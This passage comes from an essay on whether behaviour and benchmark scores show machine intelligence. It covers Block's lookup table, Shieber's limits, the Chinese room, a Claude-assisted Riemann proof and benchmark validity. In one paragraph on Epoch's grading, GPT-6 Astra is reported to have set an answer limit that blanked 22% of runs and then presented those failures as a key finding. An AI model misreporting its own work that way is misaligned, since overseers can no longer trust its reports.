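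McDermott disputes the fifth step. If someone could write a computer model of a human mind, software could run the model on every possible conversation and store its replies in a table, much as programmers store the results of a slow calculation to avoid repeating it. The table would be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

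Block's defenders could answer that the model did the thinking and the table only plays it back, as a film plays back a performance. That description is natural, but it concedes that the table's sensible replies are evidence of intelligence somewhere in its history. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection, that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show its lack of intelligence, without looking at its internal processes.

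### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimates the table's size. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences. Block arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller table would contain only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, this table would still need to cover 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences.

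The entropy of English gives another estimate. If a stretch of text carries B bits of information, there are roughly 2ᴮ likely versions of it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, assumes one bit per character, five characters per word and 200 words per minute. If the judge talked the whole time, the table would have to cover roughly this many possibilities:

| Length of test | Words | Bits | Possible sequences |
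|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 | 167 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 1 minute | 200 | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10¹⁵⁰⁵ |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | 60,000 | 10¹⁸⁰⁶² |

A judge can also say unlikely things, so a complete table would have to be larger still.

Shieber compares these figures with the most information the universe could hold. He assumes that every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale at which ordinary ideas of distance stop working, stores one bit, and reaches a generous total of 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size could handle about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 800 words.

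Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), adds that the machine has to fetch its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a memory the size of the universe would take billions of years to search. This limit reduces the longest test the machine could pass to about 27 seconds. At a more realistic storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine with a spherical memory one mile in radius could last only 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

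### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block answers the objection that nobody could build his machine by pointing out that he is attacking a definition, and a definition has to fit every possible case. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks such cases are too remote to matter. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), which Shieber quotes, he regrets that philosophers responded to Turing with "interminable arguing about imaginary counterexamples". He considers the test more than strong enough for any machine that could really take it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland finds a similar reply, based on the practical limits of storage, in Turing's 1952 broadcast.

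Block and Dennett can both be right, because Block is asking what intelligence is and Dennett is asking what counts as evidence of it. A fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, so we shouldn't define a biased coin as one that does. But anyone who saw it happen should conclude that the coin was biased. Similarly, passing a long and varied test can be excellent evidence of intelligence even if it is not the definition of intelligence.

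Dennett also suggested changing the definition to exclude any system whose computing needs grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that the condition would work, because human brains might face the same exponential growth and merely put it off long enough to get through a conversation.

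Block is right that the new definition no longer refers only to behaviour. Shieber accepts this, but argues that behaviour can still show whether a system meets the internal condition. His argument begins with sampling. Suppose we count a system as having a general ability if it can reply sensibly to more than half of all possible lines of questioning. A judge picks k of them at random, and the system handles at least three quarters. The chance that a system without the general ability would do so well is less than

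e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 random tests, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

A lookup table that covers even half of all possible lines of questioning must be nearly as large as one that covers them all. For a test longer than a minute, such a table wouldn't fit in the universe. So a real system that keeps passing tests of that length almost certainly has a general ability and isn't looking up complete conversations.

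This depends on the questions being random and secret. If a system's developer knows the judge's 1,000 questions in advance, the system needs a table with only 1,000 entries. Shieber points out that a transcript therefore proves little to anyone but the judge, since a company could arrange a demonstration around questions its system handles well. He also shows that simultaneous tests can fail, giving a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters.

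Shieber shows that Block's table gives us no practical reason to doubt that anything that passes the Turing test is intelligent. He doesn't claim to have proved that it is, and he leaves open whether another argument could give us a reason to doubt it.

### Compression as a condition on the mechanism

Compression plays a different role in Shieber's argument than in the Hutter Prize. A system that can answer far more questions than it has room to store answers for must be using patterns that connect the answers, so it is in effect a compressed version of the table. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek made a similar proposal in the 1990s, which was to add a requirement to the Turing test that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world.

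Multiplication is a simple example. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a table of the products at 20 bits each would take about 16 million bits. A program could easily store that table, so we couldn't tell from correct answers whether it was calculating. But there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. The instructions for long multiplication stay almost the same length, but no computer could store all those products, so a program that reliably multiplies random 20-digit numbers must be calculating.

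A smaller program isn't necessarily more intelligent. The condition only requires a system to be far smaller than a table of everything it can do. If two systems both meet it by a wide margin, making one a few bits smaller doesn't affect Block's objection. Bits per character, by contrast, is a score on which every small improvement counts. Compactness isn't enough by itself, since a pocket calculator is compact. Shieber's criterion also requires the ability to talk sensibly about anything.

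Language models meet the condition easily. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each occupies about 1.1 trillion bits. On Shieber's assumptions, a complete table of that size could cover only about 40 bits of conversation, or eight words, so a model that replies sensibly to most longer questions can't be Block's machine.

The size argument doesn't rule out a large amount of memorisation. Block imagined a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like ELIZA's, and thought it might match an ordinary person who was bored or not paying attention. A real model could likewise reason about some questions and recite answers to others. Researchers can't work out the proportions from the size argument, so they have to test the model on questions that weren't in its training data.

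Block also described compact machines that he thought might lack intelligence. One would simulate every particle in a person's body and work out what that person would type. It could keep going for years without needing a larger memory, so neither Dennett's condition nor Shieber's would exclude it. But many people would say that a perfect simulation of someone thinking through a problem is also thinking it through. According to Shieber, Block later said that this part of his paper went too far.

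### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument of this kind. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English, and people outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. The rules are so good that the answers could have come from a native speaker.

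Searle argues that the person following the rules doesn't understand a word of the conversation, and that a computer running a program also only follows rules. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good the program is. Block's argument is much narrower because it excludes only a trivial mechanism and allows a computer with a richer one to be intelligent.

The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that the memorised program might understand things that the person running it doesn't. Shieber calls Searle's starting point an "article of faith". Block thinks some symbol-processing systems operated by a person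 inside would be intelligent and others wouldn't, depending on whether their internal states affect one another as ours do.

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker, so he is not arguing that computers can't do things. Someone who needs a letter translated could rely on the room, and no question in Chinese would reveal that it lacks understanding, as Searle thinks it does.

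### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People easily confuse three claims about a system: that it can do something, that it understands what it is doing, and that it is intelligent. A recent mathematical result shows how much these claims differ. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

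A good mark in an algebra exam is a sign that a student could solve other algebra problems. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis directly demonstrates the ability to prove it, and nothing anyone discovers about how Claude works could make the hypothesis unproved. Software checked each step, so the result does not depend on a judge's impression, as ELIZA's success did.

It is less clear whose ability the proof demonstrates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Their success shows that they could prove it together, but it doesn't establish what Claude could have done alone or whether it could solve other equally hard problems.

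An unintelligent mechanism could, in principle, have produced the proof. Block's table couldn't, because nobody had a proof to put in it, but a very short program could write out every possible Lean text in order of length, check each one, and stop when it found a valid proof. The program would not need any understanding of prime numbers.

The problem with searching blindly for a proof is the time it takes. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a later version of the proof with 76,000 lines. If each line involved only one choice between two options, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length to check, a number with almost 23,000 digits. A much shorter proof may exist, but blind search would still be hopeless unless that proof were extremely short.

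So Shieber's limit on storage needs a matching limit on time. Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought the task of intelligence was to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". By that standard, the proof is strong evidence of intelligence in the process that found it, because something had to steer the search towards promising steps. Alpöge did some of the steering, and Claude seems to have done much of it. Chollet would still want to know how much training Claude needed, since he counts efficient learning, not the resulting skill, as intelligence.

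In September 2026, two months before the proof appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

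This is compatible with saying that the Riemann proof is not a proxy, because a result can be direct evidence of one thing and indirect evidence of another. The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but it is only an indirect sign that mathematicians now understand prime numbers better. In the past, a proof usually brought understanding, since anyone who proved a famous conjecture had to find ideas they could hold in their head and teach to others. A computer-checked proof can be correct without anyone having followed it. Just reading 17 million lines, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The later version would take less than three days at that speed, though hardly anyone could follow it so quickly.

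The medallists were concerned with what people understand. Turing's oral exam would be a reasonable first test of whether Claude understands the proof. Mathematicians could ask why a particular step is necessary, which parts would fail if one assumption changed, and whether the main idea works on a problem that nobody has tried. Good answers would be evidence that Claude has the kind of mental model that Queloz and Beckmann call understanding. Searle wouldn't count good or bad answers as evidence, because he had already ruled out understanding.

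## Do benchmark scores measure capability, or only go along with it?

Most evidence about AI ability comes from benchmark scores, which need much more interpretation than a proof checked by software. Huang and colleagues compared compression with "intelligence", which they measured by average scores on 12 benchmarks. Researchers who changed a model's entropy also judged the effect by the model's scores on tests such as MATH500. If those tests measure something other than ability, a correlation with their scores is weak evidence about ability.

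### What makes a test valid

Researchers cannot measure reasoning or anxiety directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such attributes constructs, and in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) they explained how researchers could justify a test of one. Researchers first use a theory of the attribute to predict how test scores should relate to other things, then check whether they do. Scores on a test of arithmetic reasoning, for example, should rise after good teaching, agree with other tests of arithmetic reasoning, and have little to do with neat handwriting. If a prediction fails, something is wrong with the test or the theory. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute.

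Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test. A written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two main threats to validity that Messick identified. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the attribute it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also depend on something other than that attribute.

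Many AI developers use AIME, a mathematics competition, as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Tests of AI agents that book flights illustrate the second problem. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, presumably because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking alone. An agent that scores 50% on such a test might have succeeded on only 12 of every 62 tasks that required it to do something.

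Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler and stricter standard in *The Concept of Validity*. In their view, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. Day length also correlates with temperature over a year, but it doesn't measure temperature, however strong the correlation, because warm weather doesn't make the days longer.

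By this standard, even the correlation of −0.93 that Huang and colleagues found can't show that bits per character or the benchmarks measure intelligence. The standard also creates a problem for human IQ tests. If abilities help one another grow, as van der Maas and colleagues suggest, the general factor g might summarise people's scores without causing them. Cronbach and Meehl could still accept an IQ score that fitted a well-supported pattern of predictions, but Borsboom and colleagues would have to say that it didn't measure general intelligence, because no such thing would exist to cause the score.

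AI researchers can sometimes meet the strict standard for a narrow ability. For example, they could find the part of a network that carries digits in long multiplication, disrupt it, and check that the model then makes carrying errors. Nobody has found anything comparable for "reasoning" or "intelligence", so there are much stronger grounds for believing that a multiplication test measures multiplication than that a general intelligence test measures general intelligence.

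### How benchmark designers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers handle these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed these down using keywords and a language model. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
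|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Comes with evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. These figures are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper had an average agreement of only 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

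The low use of statistics matters a great deal and is easy to fix. Suppose two models score 60% and 65%, each on a different random set of 100 questions of the same kind. Chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point lead would mean very little. With 1,000 questions each, the typical shift falls to about 2 points, and the same lead becomes fairly convincing.

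A benchmark with no stated definition may still be good, so it also helps to examine the tests themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews other people's benchmarks. In October 2026 it graded one as Verified and three as Flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Caban argues that when each stage of testing an AI agent loses some validity, the losses compound. If writing the tasks preserves 70% of a test's validity, simulating the users 80% and judging the results 75%, the whole test keeps only 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and he couldn't measure the judging stage for any of the benchmarks he examined, so nobody can calculate their overall validity this way yet. He also cites more useful, concrete evidence, including a study in which an agent's success rate changed by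 up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

Companies also have reasons to want high scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. The paper also criticises OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created, under an arrangement that both organisations kept quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft admit that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove. A developer can also raise a score openly by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test.

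### Different tests that rank models alike

If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked predictions like this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings.

Except for summarising tests, benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual questions. They hid a fifth of the models' results on each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, first by giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

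| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from using separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One test of refusing harmful requests and one of not refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

The last row is a useful check on the method. A model that refuses nearly everything does well on that row's first test and badly on its second, and the method detected this difference. It found no such difference between reasoning and knowledge.

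The way a benchmark is marked also affected how it ranked models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (0.275 against 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, written answers checked against a key, and written answers judged by another language model. Format and subject are hard to separate completely because many of the refusal tests used a model as judge. However, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

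Some benchmarks may even measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, for example, is meant to detect social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Companies releasing a model often report this score as their only measure of bias, so an improvement in reasoning could look like an improvement in fairness.

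### How researchers reduce many scores to one

When very different tests rank models similarly, a single number can summarise each model's scores, just as g summarises a person's scores on mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Desai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues in support of one dominant dimension, although that study also identified narrower factors, including one for reasoning.

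The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known number of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combined about 40 benchmarks and about 200 models. They gave each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which psychologists already use to analyse test questions:

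expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Here are two invented benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a hard one with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
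| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

The easy benchmark separates the first two models well, and the hard one separates the last two. Running the calculation backwards turns scores into abilities:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

So a model that has taken only the easy test and scored 73% has an ability of 1, and we can compare it with a model that has taken only the hard test.

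Real scores never fit perfectly. If a model scored 95% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, the first result would imply an ability of 3 and the second an ability of 2. The method would give an estimate between the two, and readers couldn't tell from the published figure that the results were inconsistent. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model by one number is an oversimplification.

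The units are also arbitrary. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. A model with an index of 166 is therefore not 2% more capable than one with 162.

Index scores for separate subjects restore some of the lost detail. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time.

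### Why one factor might dominate

A strong general factor in AI scores could arise mostly from scale. Suppose that models' reasoning and knowledge scores each correlate 0.9 with training compute and are otherwise unrelated. They would then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but it would reflect how much the developer spent on computing.

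Benchmark scores are likely to go along with capability, even if they don't measure it, when the models tested differ greatly in size. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so the largest would differ from the smallest in nearly any skill. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on their general factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

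Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most developers train models on large collections of web text, which contain facts, arguments and computer code. A developer who collects more and better text will probably improve a model's scores on history, logic and programming at once, even if the model learns each subject separately. Many models also descend from the same base model, so 50 models may provide much less evidence than 50 people would.

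The general factor may still be real. Extra training might strengthen one general ability that raises every score, or it might teach many separate skills. The correlations would look the same either way, as they do under the rival explanations of g. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a model further on a single subject, such as geometry, and check whether its scores in law and biology also rise. They could also compare models that had the same amount of training, because a factor that came only from scale should largely disappear among them.

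### A tie on the index and a gap at work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also tested both on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

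*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the grading using an earlier round in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the AI's work meets, and Epoch could safely hand over the task only at 100%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who submitted that would have to redo the work, however many other requirements it met.

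Several things could explain why two models tie on the index but differ by 17 points at work. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that software can mark, so judgement and taste are under-represented. The two models may have different strengths that cancel out in the average, or one developer may have trained harder on benchmark-like problems. The gap could also be partly luck, because the first round had only 11 tasks.

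A formula that Peh and colleagues give shows how much the number of tasks matters. If r is the reliability of a single task, meaning the correlation we would expect between scores on two such tasks, then the reliability of a test with k tasks is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In people, performance on one realistic task predicts performance on another only weakly. If the correlation between tasks were 0.2 for AI models as well, a score based on 11 tasks would have a reliability of 0.73, and one based on 206 tasks would have a reliability of 0.98.

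A different test, with 206 tasks, gives the opposite result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. That doesn't show that Epoch's graders were wrong, because two reliable tests can measure different things, and chip design has little in common with drafting a short research article. Kan and colleagues did find GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, where its predecessor also trailed on Epoch's index.

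The Remote Labor Index also relies on human judgement. It measures how often an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out in 2025, and 15.8% for the later Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. So benchmark scores have risen alongside real progress in paid work, although "real work", like "intelligence", is not a single quantity.

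### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes the first two versions as measuring passive fluid intelligence, the ability to work out a new rule from a few examples. The third version puts an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it has to discover both the rules and the goal.

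Scores on these tests have risen very fast, but newer versions have also produced very low scores. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that leading models scored under 1% on the third, although people could solve every environment.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
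| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the annual contest | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | under 1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
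| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the annual contest | 91% |

The contest results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The same model scored 70.3% and 100% on the same test because it was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and gives it tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness was an adapter for OpenAI's models, which Fortune (2026) describes as particularly powerful.

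The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's 100% came from a different harness, so comparing it with Fable's 79% would compare two harnesses as well as two models.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 70.3% measures how well the model does with the same equipment as its competitors, and the 100% measures what the model and the adapter can do together. Researchers could find out how much the adapter contributes by trying it with a much weaker model. If that model also scored close to 100%, the adapter would deserve most of the credit. If it still failed, that would suggest the adapter helps only a model that already has the underlying ability.

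Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, called the earlier GPT-6 Astra's results impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he denies that they prove general intelligence and says the key question is how robust the ability is, which is a fair question about any single test.

### What it means to have a capability

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, passing or failing a test does not prove whether a model has the ability being tested.

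*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives an account that allows for both. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Capability therefore depends on what would happen under suitable conditions, while a score records what happened under one set of conditions.

It is hard to decide what counts as trying. A language model may continue a question with more questions, without trying to answer it, because it has learned to imitate exam papers. An evaluator can give clear instructions, try several prompts and supply reasonable tools before treating a failure as evidence of inability. A little training can also help. Gao and colleagues greatly raised a model's mathematics score by minimising its entropy on one problem, which probably revealed ability that the first score did not reflect. With enough training,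 however, the evaluator is teaching the model something new, and there is no sharp line between revealing an ability and teaching one.

"Reliably" needs a threshold as well. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt. If it makes 500 attempts and software can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. On this account, the model alone lacks the capability, but the model and the checking software together have it. The combined success rate may be the one that matters for a mathematical proof, where software can check each attempt, but for medical advice it is the model's success rate on a single attempt, because a patient may act on the first answer.

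On this account, some benchmark scores are good evidence of narrow capabilities. A model that solves hundreds of new algebra problems under ordinary conditions can solve problems of that kind, and this conclusion doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The agents that passed flight-booking tasks by doing nothing lacked the capability being tested, because they would have failed any task that required changing a booking. The further a claim goes beyond the tested tasks, the more evidence it needs from outside the test.

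### Scores that are useful because they predict

People who rely on benchmarks can accept nearly all of this and still defend them. A bank, for example, can use a credit score without a theory of honesty. If a benchmark score predicts how well a model will do on new tasks, it is useful whether or not it measures intelligence.

The single-ability model makes predictions that can fail. Suppose researchers write a new benchmark, and models with abilities of 3 and 5 score 50% and 98% on it. The formula gives the benchmark a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, and predicts that a model with an ability of 4 will score 88%. If such predictions were regularly wrong, the index would be a poor guide. Desai and colleagues' results are encouraging because a single ability predicted hidden answers in both reasoning and knowledge almost as well as two separate abilities did.

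The index can also track change over time, whether or not it captures the nature of intelligence. Ho and colleagues used it to estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold each year. In simulations, they could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months.

But success at one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee success at another. Peh and colleagues describe the use of a test as a chain of inferences, from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to real work, and then to a decision. Desai and colleagues predicted hidden answers from other answers on the same benchmarks, so their results support only the second inference. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is a reason for caution about the third.

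Prediction also becomes less dependable once people try to raise the score. A credit score works less well after borrowers learn which habits improve it, and a model trained on thousands of puzzles resembling a benchmark may gain 20 points on it without getting better at anything else. The strict view of Borsboom and colleagues is useful here because if only the ability could raise the score, a developer would have to improve the ability to get a higher score. But if the two were merely correlated in earlier models, a developer can raise the score without improving the ability. Evaluators can't detect this from the old correlation, so they have to keep checking the score against new tasks that the developer hasn't seen.
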